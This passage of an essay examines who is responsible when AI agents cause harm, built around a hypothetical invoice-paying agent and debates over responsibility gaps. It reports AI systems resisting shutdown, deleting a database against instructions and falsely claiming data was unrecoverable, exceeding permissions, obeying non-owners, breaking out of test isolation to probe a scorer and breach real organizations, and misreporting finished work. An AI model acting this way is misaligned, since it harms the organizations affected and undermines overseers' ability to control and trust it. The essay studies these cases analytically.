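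Chalmers holds that the thread survives even if the provider switches to another model mid-conversation. Among the candidates in the literature, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is one model running in one conversation on whatever hardware, so switching models brings in a new individual. Their view seems right for skill. If the company's system sends simple invoices to a cheap model and hard ones to a better one, the weakness with decimals belongs to whichever model read the invoice. An instructed goal fits Chalmers's view better, since the second model receives the instructions along with the rest of the conversation.

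Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the model's parameters connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results for every earlier fragment of text and uses them to predict the next one. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, the prediction of the 101st fragment draws on 64,000 links to these stored results, each carrying 128 numbers. A sceptic could answer that the results contain nothing new, since a program running the same model can recompute them from the transcript. In any case, the links end with the conversation. If the company starts a new conversation for each invoice, the instance that skipped the check may have ended seconds after the payment.

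The character is a more plausible candidate than it sounds. Shanahan describes language models as playing a distribution of characters at once, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B often takes on a human identity as soon as a prompt gives it a role. In one exchange it described itself as both a language model and an engineer who specialized in optimizing systems. Training on a narrow task can shift a model's whole character, as Betley and colleagues found with insecure code. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take the character seriously as a candidate too, either within one instance or across all instances of a model.

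Suppose a thousand copies of a model tend to skip a check, and one of them happens to receive a false invoice. The skipped check seems attributable to all the copies together. Training stored the tendency in weights they share, so the copy that received the invoice is no worse than the other 999. But if a different prompt would remove the tendency, the model has it only when playing a certain role, and whoever wrote the prompt had some influence over which aim was active.

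Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that a legal sanction can change behaviour only if it falls on whatever has the goals. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and everyone blames Anna for what either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy so long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and the law has to punish both.

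By this standard, the thousand copies are one agent if each works towards the queue being empty, and a thousand agents if each works towards being the one that empties it. The record of payments would look the same in either case. Experimental evidence on how models treat their copies is limited. When Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, although the added sentence may only have drawn the models' attention to the shutdown.

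The counting gets even harder over time, because a developer may update the model, a deployer may rewrite the instructions, and somebody may clear the agent's notes. By the time anyone investigates the payment, the agent that made it may have changed so much that only its name is the same.

### What skill shows about judgement

Employers use hard tests to find people they can trust with easy work. This is reasonable because someone who can reconstruct a bankrupt firm's books has usually spent years working with invoices and colleagues, and has learned when a bill looks odd enough to justify a phone call.

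An AI agent can acquire the first ability without the second. Arbel and colleagues describe a stage of training in which developers reward a model for mathematical proofs, programs and puzzles. Software can check these answers without human help, so the model can practise on vast numbers of examples. Software can't check whether an odd-looking invoice deserves a phone call, so the model gets much less practice at that kind of judgement.

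AI systems can perform very unevenly. By the start of 2026, they could complete software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. Yet in July 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite explicit instructions not to change anything. It then falsely claimed that nobody could recover the data. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but a human engineer with comparable technical ability would be unlikely to do it by mistake.

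Uneven skill also weakens a common argument for negligence. If an expert accountant misreads a simple total, people conclude that she wasn't paying attention, because she was clearly able to read it. The same conclusion about the invoice agent would be hasty, because its success with a badly scanned contract in three currencies doesn't show that it could have read $1,000.00 correctly. The only way to find out is to test it on similar totals.

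Goal misgeneralization shows that aims can be just as uneven. Arbel and colleagues compare a trained model to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn only that the living room is forbidden, and still urinate in the bedroom.

They also suggest that extensive training in solving problems makes models inclined to pursue goals, as well as able to. They offer little evidence for this, but if it is true, skill could be misleading in a second way. People tend to expect restraint from an experienced professional, but more training of this kind might make an agent more persistent in finding a way round the payment system.

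### A thousand clerks and one model

Suppose a thousand clerks each handle a thousand invoices, and each makes one mistake that costs $9,000. A thousand instances of one model handle as many invoices and make as many mistakes, but they all make the same mistake, which occurs whenever a supplier uses a certain layout. The company then has every invoice read again, by another clerk with the same error rate if a clerk read it first, and by another instance of the same model if the model did.

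| | A thousand clerks | A thousand instances of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss | $9 million | $9 million |
| Mistakes that survive a second reading | about 1 | 1,000 |
| Loss after a second reading | about $9,000 | $9 million |

If two clerks make unrelated mistakes, the second will catch nearly all of the first's errors when checking the work, but a second instance of an AI system misreads the same page layout as the first and so misses the resulting errors.

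Shared mistakes also arrive together. Let n readers each receive one invoice in an unfamiliar layout, and let q be the chance that any one of them misreads it. The expected number of mistakes is nq however the readers are related, but the variance of that number is

nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two readers' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if all the readers succeed or fail together. With a thousand readers and a 1% chance of misreading, the company should expect ten mistakes. If the readers are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so the number will nearly always be between 1 and 20. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is about 100. In 99 cases out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and in the other case all thousand payments are wrong. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 32.

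Real instances are not perfectly correlated, since Hägele and colleagues measured scattered errors. But a second reader from another developer may not be independent either. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that the same questions tend to be difficult for different models.

A clerk who makes the same mistake a thousand times is usually more to blame than one who makes it once, because the clerk has ignored many chances to notice it. This reasoning does not apply to a thousand instances of a model that make the same mistake while working at the same time and sharing no notes, because none of them had any warning. Each mistake adds equally to the loss. The last instance is no more to blame than the first, though anyone who could see the running total becomes more to blame as the mistakes accumulate.

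Shared aims can also weaken safeguards that rely on people acting independently. Companies often require two signatures on a large payment, so that a fraud normally needs two dishonest people. If training has given the invoice agent a tendency to skip the check, two copies of it can both sign without checking. A thousand clerks under the same pressure to hurry would probably include somebody who complained, while a thousand copies of the agent might not, although they would also need only one correction.

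### Punishment and retraining

Robert Sparrow argued that a machine can't be responsible for what it does, because it can't suffer punishment in the way responsibility requires. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, replies that a company can't suffer either, yet people punish companies. This shows that punishment doesn't require the offender to have feelings. It is less clear that punishment would make sense if nobody felt anything, since people do feel the effects when a company is fined: its shareholders lose wealth, and its managers may lose their jobs.

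John Danaher is more concerned with the victims. People who suffer a serious wrong want somebody punished, but when a machine has caused the harm, there may be no suitable person to punish. Danaher calls this a retribution gap. Compensation doesn't close it, and the danger is that people will find a scapegoat. The company is unlikely to want revenge over $9,000, but the family of someone killed by a machine might.

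In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin sets this worry aside because revenge feeds cycles of violence and civilized societies already discourage it. Her main reply is that blame conditions people to behave well, whatever their reasons for doing so. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. He already knew that breaking promises is wrong, so the friend's resentment doesn't teach him that, but it does attach an unpleasant consequence to breaking them. Gogoshin thinks a robot could be conditioned without feeling anything unpleasant, for example if a learning program treated people's disapproval as a negative reward.

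She admits that a robot can't feel guilty and that nobody can really forgive it, so a person who blames one faces a "blame vacuum". She suggests that institutions should make amends on behalf of robots, as she thinks they should for some people who can't do so themselves.

Gogoshin holds that responsibility requires the capacity to follow moral norms reliably, and that adults who constantly break them despite blame lack this capacity. If the same applies to machines, the odd consequence is that an invoice agent that occasionally skipped the check could be responsible, but one that kept skipping it no matter how much it was corrected would not be.

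*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should begin by asking which obligations it is useful to give an AI system, not what the system really is. Its precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim. The law treats the ship as a defendant, though nobody thinks it is conscious, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or cancel its registration. This might deter others, satisfy the victims, remove a faulty system from service or lead to its reform. Of these, only satisfying the victims depends on anyone's wish for retribution.

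The proposal is for long-running agents that keep memories. It is most persuasive for an agent that nobody owns, such as one that keeps paying for its own servers after its owner has died. The invoice agent's owner is easy to find, so there is less need to arrest the agent.

Copying makes such sanctions difficult to enforce. Leibo and colleagues note that a sanctioned agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and open another. Sanctions can also be too narrow. A court could fairly sanction one clerk in a thousand and let the rest carry on, but if an agent's fault is a learned aim, sanctioning one copy leaves 999 others with the same fault. Leibo and colleagues also describe an alternative in which an agent's supervisors and peers, and later agents of the same lineage, face milder sanctions or closer scrutiny.

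Arbel and colleagues argue that sanctions can deter a system that feels nothing, as long as they obstruct its goals. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued, so its managers would have something to lose. A fine that reduced the invoice agent's computing budget would slow its work on the queue, and a capable agent might start checking invoices to avoid the fine. But its aim would still be an empty queue, so it would have no reason to check an invoice when it could tell that nobody would notice the omission. The fine would do even less to prevent the misread decimal, because it wouldn't improve the agent's reading, although it might give the agent a reason to read an invoice twice.

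Retraining can change an agent's aim directly, whereas punishment gives an offender a reason to change and leaves the choice to him. A retrained agent never considers such a reason, and if the retraining works, the agent no longer has a bad aim to conceal. If the retraining partly works, the agent may have learned to check invoices only in circumstances that resemble its training, and this won't be apparent from its records. Retraining also changes every copy, including those that never met a false invoice. Correcting 999 copies that share the faulty tendency seems sensible, even though it would be outrageous to punish 999 clerks for a colleague's offence.

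The contrast with human practice is sharpest for aims. However careless a clerk has been, her employer may not replace her values without her consent, which is what the dean's brainwashers did to Beth. Gogoshin would say that ordinary blame is a weaker form of programming too, but it leaves people able to reject what they are taught. There is hardly any contrast for skill. An employer who sends a clerk on a course about decimals isn't punishing her or interfering with her character, and the developer who trains the agent to read decimals is doing much the same thing.

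### The child, the animal, the professional and the company

People often compare AI agents to more familiar cases. The table gives a rough judgement of whether four such comparisons account for the ways an AI system differs from a single adult.

| Comparison | Many copies or changing parts | Skill without judgement | The same mistake everywhere | Correction that isn't punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
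| Child | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Trained animal | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hired professional | No | No | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

An AI agent differs from a child in what it knows and how it develops. Courtenage says that people excuse children because children lack full knowledge of harm, but a language model can explain at length why paying false invoices is harmful. The company also can't wait for its agent to grow up, because a model whose training has finished doesn't mature with age. The comparison with a child does account for uneven skill, since nobody expects a nine-year-old chess champion to have an adult's judgement. It also correctly suggests that habits can come before reasons. Gogoshin describes how parents first use rewards and sanctions, and later explain why the conduct matters in the hope that the child will come to care about those reasons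 directly.

Comparing an AI system to a trained animal explains how its aims can go wrong better than comparing it to a person does. A puppy's owner knows how it behaves only in the rooms where she has watched it, and a developer likewise hasn't seen how a system behaves in situations that never came up in training. The animal comparison is much less helpful for understanding skill, because a dog, unlike an AI system, can't read an instruction or say that a number is unclear.

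By these criteria, the hired professional is the worst comparison, but it is the one companies act on when they give an agent a job. The comparison is right about delegation. Arbel and colleagues observe that Wal-Mart can't know every employee's private aims or watch everything they do, so the law holds employees liable for their own wrongs and also holds employers liable for some of those wrongs. A company that uses an agent gives up the same kind of oversight. It can also reasonably want the agent, like an accountant, to follow instructions and speak up when a task is beyond its ability.

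In some ways, an AI system is more like a company than a person. A company has many parts, survives their replacement, and can repeat one bad policy in every branch. It can be excellent at engineering and very bad at ethics, and its board can change its aims without punishing it. The philosopher Christian List argues that if companies can be responsible, some AI systems could be too, because what matters is whether something in the system performs the functions that responsibility requires. In a company, a compliance department or an ethics committee can provide the moral judgement. For the invoice agent, a second system that reviews its payments might do this, but it would have to be different enough from the agent to avoid making the same mistakes.

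Courtenage accepts that machines and companies both have a design that settles what they seek, which he, like Hakli and Mäkelä, compares to manipulation. But he thinks that only companies are responsible, because a company's will partly consists of the wills of its members, who can change its policies for reasons of their own. A machine's users and developers aren't parts of it, so their freedom doesn't make the machine free.

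Courtenage allows one exception. A general enough design, such as a robot whose only goal was to make people happy and which had to learn how, might leave the machine free enough to be responsible. He treats this as a future possibility because he thinks a design has to assure its makers that the machine will achieve their goal. Developers of language models already have much less assurance than that. The developer of the invoice agent chose a reward, and the agent learned an aim that the developer could not have inferred from the design. It is doubtful that this makes the agent freer, though, since an unintended aim can control an agent as completely as an intended one.

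## How responsibility divides among developers, deployers and users

If nobody can properly blame the invoice agent for the lost $9,000, the obvious alternative is to blame the developer, the company that deployed it, or the user in the accounts department who gives it a batch of invoices every morning.

With older machines, it was usually clear who was responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle. If a man uses a candle in the ordinary way and burns his house down, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. In general, the manufacturer explains in the operating manual what a machine will do, and by passing that knowledge to the operator, it also passes on control and responsibility.

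Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower adjusts itself to the traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that the lift was following and could not have predicted it. The argument that nobody is to blame in such cases has three premises:

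1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some outcomes of a learning machine, its makers and users had neither the control nor the foresight.
3. The machine isn't to blame either.
4. So nobody is to blame for those outcomes.

Matthias argued mainly for the second premise. Programmers no longer write the rules a machine follows, and they can't inspect a neural network for errors as they would inspect ordinary code. A machine that learns on the job picks up new behaviour from its surroundings and has to make mistakes to learn. People often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or draws on knowledge they lack. For example, a remote clinic uses a program to diagnose lung cancer because it has no pathologist, who could have checked the program's diagnoses.

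He did not argue for the third premise, because his subject was the human side of the problem. Sparrow's claim that machines can't suffer punishment is one argument for it. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, assumes it, as he says most philosophers who write on the subject do.

It can be acceptable for nobody to be responsible for an accident. Matthias agrees, for example, that if an operator on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars and it falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society should bear the cost. There is a responsibility gap only if somebody ought to be to blame, and much of the dispute is about whether somebody ought to be.

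Matthias's point about learning during operation also applies poorly to the invoice agent. The agent's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the developer can test the same model it sells. Whether the second premise holds then depends on how much the developer can learn from those tests.

### Whether there is a gap

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that those who want to halt the technology and those who want to bridge the responsibility gap both wrongly assume that technology poses a special problem for existing moral and legal practices. He favours a more dynamic understanding of responsibility that can accommodate the behaviour of AI systems. However flexible the practice is, people must still decide in each case who, if anyone, is responsible.

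*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) rejects the premise that responsibility requires control. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car by then, but she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that a person can be responsible without control if she helped to cause the harm, was able to weigh up the decision and knew what might follow. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon meets these conditions. He can't know when or where it will kill civilians, but he knows, or should know, that it might.

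Matthias could reply that the driver with epilepsy did have control when she picked up her car keys. The example would then show only that control can come earlier than the harm. A bigger difficulty is that every driver knows that cars sometimes hit cyclists, and people don't usually blame a careful, healthy driver for an unavoidable collision. The driver with epilepsy differs from a healthy one mainly in the size of the risk she takes. The chapter's principle that people who take risks accept responsibility for them doesn't distinguish large risks from small ones, although it does allow for responsibility without punishment.

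Köhler takes more account of the size of the risk. He regards AI systems as instruments that are also agents in a minimal sense, rather like police dogs. Whoever trains a dog must train it well enough for the job, make sure the handler can control it, and warn buyers of the dangers. The handler must not use it where the risk to bystanders is too high. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each have a 5% chance of harming a bystander, it seems to make no moral difference which one someone uses. Köhler thinks the norms for AI should be stricter than those for dogs, because designers have far more control over what they make.

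On this view, unpredictability doesn't automatically excuse anybody. A strong chess engine's unpredictable moves are harmless, but sending out an equally unpredictable armed robot would be reckless, and whoever sent it would be to blame for the result. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, the harm was an accident, so there is no responsibility gap.

This works well for the misread invoice but is less satisfying for an instrument with a learned aim, because dog handlers know a good deal about what dogs tend to want, and nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month. Köhler himself says that the norms for AI can't be fully specified until people understand its risks better.

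Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They think that in each supposed case, either the harm was an accident, so blame isn't fitting, or somebody is indirectly to blame, as a drunk is for damage he could have prevented while sober.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the real gap in these cases is in control. A control gap exists when the causal control an agent exercises doesn't match the moral control it should have or imitate. The invoice agent can move money, but it doesn't respond to the reasons for withholding it. People have a duty to close such gaps, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do it: making the agent a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, safety engineering and social control. In the blocked attempt, the payment system is an example of safety engineering. *What responsibility gaps are and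 what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes dividing it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

Looking for control gaps has the advantage that the company could find one on the agent's first day, before anything goes wrong. It could find a responsibility gap only after a loss. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks still need a test for whether a harm was an accident. Without one, it would be easy to call a harm an accident merely because nobody could find a culprit.

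Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has concentrated on only one gap, the culpability gap, in which nobody can legitimately be blamed. They add three others. In a moral accountability gap, or failure of answerability, people can't explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor relies on a program and can't tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because a private contractor holds the relevant knowledge. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

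Deciding who is to blame closes only the first gap. If the agent wrongly rejects a supplier's genuine invoice, blaming the developer won't explain the rejection to the supplier. The active gap seems the most dangerous for the company, since it comes before the harm. The developer may assume that its customers will add their own controls, while the company assumes that the developer has tested for fraud. Both assumptions can arise without machine learning, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies can produce culpability gaps too.

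Even if there were a gap in blame, it might not matter. The 2025 chapter argues that a programmer can prevent the harm from happening again by repairing the system, without punishing anybody, and that a funeral can honour a victim's dignity when there is no culprit. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further, arguing that people should sometimes welcome these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can regularly avoid blame, they will have less incentive to make systems safe. This seems a good answer to the point about repair, because the prospect of blame gives the developer a reason to look for the fault before it harms anyone.

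### Counting the human goals

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa attributes the responsibility gap to philosophers describing what a machine did and leaving out what people wanted it for. She argues that assigning responsibility correctly requires asking which human goals the machine was meant to serve and which other norms and values it should not have undermined.

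Popa applies this to two of Matthias's examples. When a learning rover falls into a hole on Mars, the fall defeats the goal of exploring the planet, so responsibility leads back to the team whose design should have accounted for such falls. When a toy robot runs around a flat and injures a child, it may be fulfilling its makers' aim of entertaining, but it has violated the norm of safety. Popa agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they couldn't fully control. She would trace responsibility, which may turn out to be shared, through the design and the institutions that approved it.

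The first question is necessary for the invoice agent because even a complete record of its calculations would not show that approving an unopened invoice was a failure.

Popa also claims that the goals of an AI system belong to the people behind it, and that any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals of theirs. This isn't true of every learned aim. The aim of the game-playing agent that ran past the coin was not a sub-goal of collecting it, and trusting familiar suppliers is not a sub-goal of paying genuine invoices. The people behind a system also don't always want the same thing. The developer wanted a fast agent that would sell, and the company wanted its money to be safe. Popa's conclusion about responsibility can still hold despite both points, but an investigator would have to ask whose goal the agent served when the goals differed, and who knew that they might.

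### Foreseeable errors and unexpected aims

Distinguishing a system's aims from its skill may narrow the dispute over responsibility gaps. A developer can measure error rates before release, so failures of skill are foreseeable and should leave little or no gap. It would then be harder to assign responsibility for learned aims that nobody chose.

Suppose the agent misreads a fraction p of all totals. The chance that it reads n test invoices without an error is

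(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that misreads one invoice total in 500 has only about a 5% chance of reading 1,500 in a row correctly. A developer whose agent does so can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate is below one in 500. If the company processes 10,000 invoices a year, it should expect at most about 20 misread totals, which at $9,000 each would cost up to about $180,000. If an independent second reading costs $2 an invoice, the company could catch most of these errors for $20,000.

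Nobody could have said in advance which totals the agent would misread. Matthias thinks this is decisive. He says in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their optimal performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the figure doesn't make anyone responsible for a particular mistake in the way they would be for a deliberate overpayment. But the company did control the decision to send 10,000 payments through a reader with a known error rate and no second reading, and it can be to blame for that decision.

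Suppose the developer tests the agent that trusts familiar suppliers. In the test invoices, as in the training data, every false invoice happens to come from an unfamiliar supplier. The agent passes all 1,500 tests, and it would pass 15,000. The calculation assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of the invoices the agent will process in use, which isn't true here. The developer didn't reward this aim, the company didn't ask for it and the user had no way of knowing about it. If any version of the invoice agent leaves a responsibility gap, this one does.

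Drawing the line between aims and skill has several problems, however. Tests of skill depend on the same assumption about sampling. An agent that reads the developer's invoices perfectly may misread every invoice from a supplier with an unusual layout, in which case the company can learn very little from the measured error rate. Conversely, the skipped check is a failure of aim that leaves no gap in responsibility, because the developer chose to reward a cleared queue, and it isn't hard to foresee that an agent rewarded for speed will cut corners.

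Developers can measure a model's tendencies. UK AISI recorded how often 23 models took unsanctioned actions, and Smyth and colleagues counted how often agents falsely claimed to have finished a review. These rates may not hold in a particular deployment, such as a company's accounts department, but they make it hard for a developer to claim it didn't know that such things happen. Ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to know better, so a developer in 2026 lacks an excuse it might have had before anyone had described goal misgeneralization.

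How specific the foresight has to be is still debatable. A developer who knows only that its agent may have picked up some unwanted aim doesn't know what to test for, but it is possible to guard against a harm without knowing its cause. If the payment system itself compared each invoice with the delivery record, it would stop payment for missing goods whether the agent had misread the record, skipped it or trusted the supplier's name. A very capable agent might find a way around the system, which is a reason to limit what it can access.

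The original claim is therefore too strong. A clean test record is good evidence of skill if the tests resemble the work, but weaker evidence of a good aim. The developer and the company have to guard against bad aims less by measuring the agent and more by limiting what it can do. Some harms that no one had reason to expect will still get past reasonable limits, and it seems fair to call these accidents, as Köhler does.

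### Dividing the invoice cases

Each party's responsibility depends on which parts of the arrangement it controlled, whether it could have known of a fault in them, and whether it profited. The first table covers the case where the developer sells the agent ready-made and the company runs its own payment system.

| | Who controlled it | Who could have known of a fault | Who profited |
|---|---|---|---|
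| Training objective | Developer | Developer | Developer, by selling a fast agent; company, through cheaper work |
| Instructed goal | Company; user, for each batch | Company and user | Company |
| Skill | Developer; company, by choosing the model and its settings | Developer, from tests; company, from a trial on its own invoices | Developer and company |
| Checks | Company | Company; user, if payments look odd | Company, by saving money when it omits them |

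The user appears least often. She controls only the batch and her own instructions, and she probably earns the same salary whether or not the agent saves the company money. She is also nearest to the payment when it goes wrong, so she risks being blamed by the company.

The second table gives a rough judgement of what each party owes in the four versions of the case.

| | Developer | Company | User |
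|---|---|---|---|
| Misread invoice | An honest error rate, and a correction if the rate was wrong | A trial on its own invoices, a second reading of large payments, and the loss if it knew the rate | A report of any total that looks wrong |
| Skipped check | An account of the reward, retraining, a warning to every customer and most of the loss | An account of why it had no control on payments, and perhaps part of the loss | A report if approvals come suspiciously fast |
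| Blocked attempt | The same account, retraining and warning, but no compensation | A report to the developer | Leaving the block in place |
| Undetectable forgery | An explanation, if the company asks for one | The loss, unless it can recover the money from the forger | An explanation of what she did |

In the misread invoice example, honestly disclosing the error rate serves the same purpose as Matthias's operating manual. Once the company knows that the agent misreads one total in 500, it can decide whether to accept the risk or pay for a second reading, and much of the responsibility passes to it. Even more passes to the company if it chose the lowest reasoning setting to save money. If the developer hid the error rate, the responsibility stays with the developer.

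A developer can't transfer responsibility for a learned aim in this way if it doesn't know about the aim, because it can't describe it in the manual. A general warning that "the agent may pursue unintended goals" gives the customer little to act on. This may be the most important practical difference between the two kinds of failure. The developer can share the risk of errors with an informed customer, but it remains best placed to discover a bad aim, since it holds the training record and sees reports from every customer.

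The developer's conduct is the same in the blocked attempt as in the skipped check. It owes no compensation because there is no loss, but its duty to correct the agent and warn other customers is just as urgent, since they may have no such block. The company deserves credit for the block, but less if it saw the agent attempt the payment and told nobody.

Profit matters most in the forgery case, where nobody on the company's side is at fault. The company gains from every payment the agent handles cheaply, so it seems reasonable for it to cover the occasional loss that no one could have prevented. Covering the loss does not imply blame, and the law can distribute losses differently.

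### Many people and several agents

Money and blame divide differently. If the developer pays $6,000 of the loss, the company bears only the remaining $3,000. But the developer's choice of a bad reward doesn't by itself make the company less to blame for having no control on payments. Reasonable reliance on somebody else can reduce a person's blame. The 2025 chapter compares two soldiers who mean to kill the same terror suspect. The first kills him with a pistol. The second uses a drone, but a manufacturing error makes it pick out the wrong person, and he kills somebody else. The chapter suggests that most people would hold the second soldier less responsible for the death he caused, because he relied on mistaken information from the drone.

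When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be very hard to tell how responsible each of them is. The chapter's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap because some people are responsible, but their shares are hard to work out.

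Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he said the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type, even if she did everything the duty required. The driver therefore owes the family an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

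An accident with a self-driving lorry could involve software engineers, testers, compliance officers, the designers of the warning display and the person on board. Many of them might meet Kiener's condition, so the victim's family would have many people to question and might be passed from one to the next. The argument for a gap is about blame and Kiener is concerned with answerability, so the two don't conflict. Both could be right about the undetectable forgery, where nobody at the company or the developer is to blame, but the company's owners can still ask the company and the developer what precautions they took.

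Kiener differs here from Smith and Shoemaker, who connect answerability to a person's judgements. The driver's judgement was faultless, so they would say he has nothing to answer for. His duty to speak to the family is hard to deny, but whether it is a kind of responsibility or just ordinary decency may be partly a question about words.

The parties become harder to separate when agents run for weeks and talk to strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents with email accounts, lasting memory and wide control over their own virtual computers, then asked 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The paper distinguishes the provider, which supplies the language model, from the owner, who configures the agent and can change its permissions, and from non-owners, meaning anyone else who interacts with the agent.

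The provider influences the agent's conduct through training and system-level constraints, and the owner through instruction files, permissions and settings. But the agents could also edit their own instruction files during a conversation, so an owner might write careful instructions and later find the agent following different ones. An agent's surroundings can therefore change what it does after the developer has finished with it. Matthias emphasized this feature, which an agent with fixed weights seemed to lack.

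In one case, an agent in a conflict over keeping something confidential had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its whole email client instead, without properly verifying that the sensitive information was gone. The provider trained the model that chose this drastic remedy. The owner let the agent disable the client but gave it no way to delete a single message. Whoever pressed for confidentiality also contributed, but had no authority over the agent's settings. The owner seems to deserve a large share of the blame because of the permissions, though an owner can hardly anticipate every missing tool that might matter.

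Some agents complied with instructions from non-owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Suppose a supplier's agent persuades the company's agent that deliveries from trusted suppliers don't need to be checked. The supplier may not have intended this, and the agent's developer may never have dealt with the company. By Kiener's condition, the supplier is answerable if it had a duty to guard against what its agent tells other agents. It is far from obvious that people now recognize such a duty, but one could argue that they should, since only the supplier can both see and correct its agent's messages.

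Shapira and colleagues' experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. The participants were trying to cause trouble, the software had many faults, and people started most of the agents' actions. Shapira and colleagues say they use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and they make no claim that the agents are moral agents.

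### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

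OpenAI had trained these agents, put them to work and given them their task, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user. Hugging Face was none of these and had accepted no risk. If METR is right about the motive, this was mainly a failure of aim, because the agents were skilled enough to succeed at something they shouldn't have been doing. One might also expect training that rewards high scores to produce an interest in the scorer, although METR's finding doesn't establish that training caused it here.

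OpenAI might have an excuse on Matthias's view if it could not have predicted this particular attack, but on Köhler's view it would be responsible if it knew of the general danger. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that a model which learns to cheat on tests can go on to other misconduct. OpenAI also controlled the isolation that failed. Isolation limits what agents can do, whatever their aims, so its failure is a reason to hold OpenAI responsible even if METR has misread the motive.

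The other incidents that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July look different. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three of the company's models had broken into real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, with the first incident in April. A cybersecurity test often tells a model to break into a practice target. If these tests did so, and the models mistook the real organizations for practice targets, the models were pursuing the goal they were given and the serious mistake was in the configuration. If the models carried on despite clear signs that the targets were real, their aims would be at fault as well. In either case, whoever configured the tests controlled the part that failed.

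Both companies accepted causal responsibility by acknowledging their own models' part in the breaches. OpenAI said in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had likely carried out the attack. Both companies also took some responsibility for preventing more breaches. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

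In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped training its newest models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. A pause like this delays the developer and costs it money, and it does more than an apology to prevent the next breach. But it doesn't compensate the organizations whose systems the agents have already entered, and a company can pause training without admitting blame.

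## How the law treats intention and performance

Legal responsibility only partly matches moral responsibility. A court can order a company to pay for a harm that was nobody's fault, and a victim with a good moral complaint can lose because she can't prove it. But judges dealt with wrong aims and poor performance long before AI agents existed, and they usually treat the two in different branches of the law.

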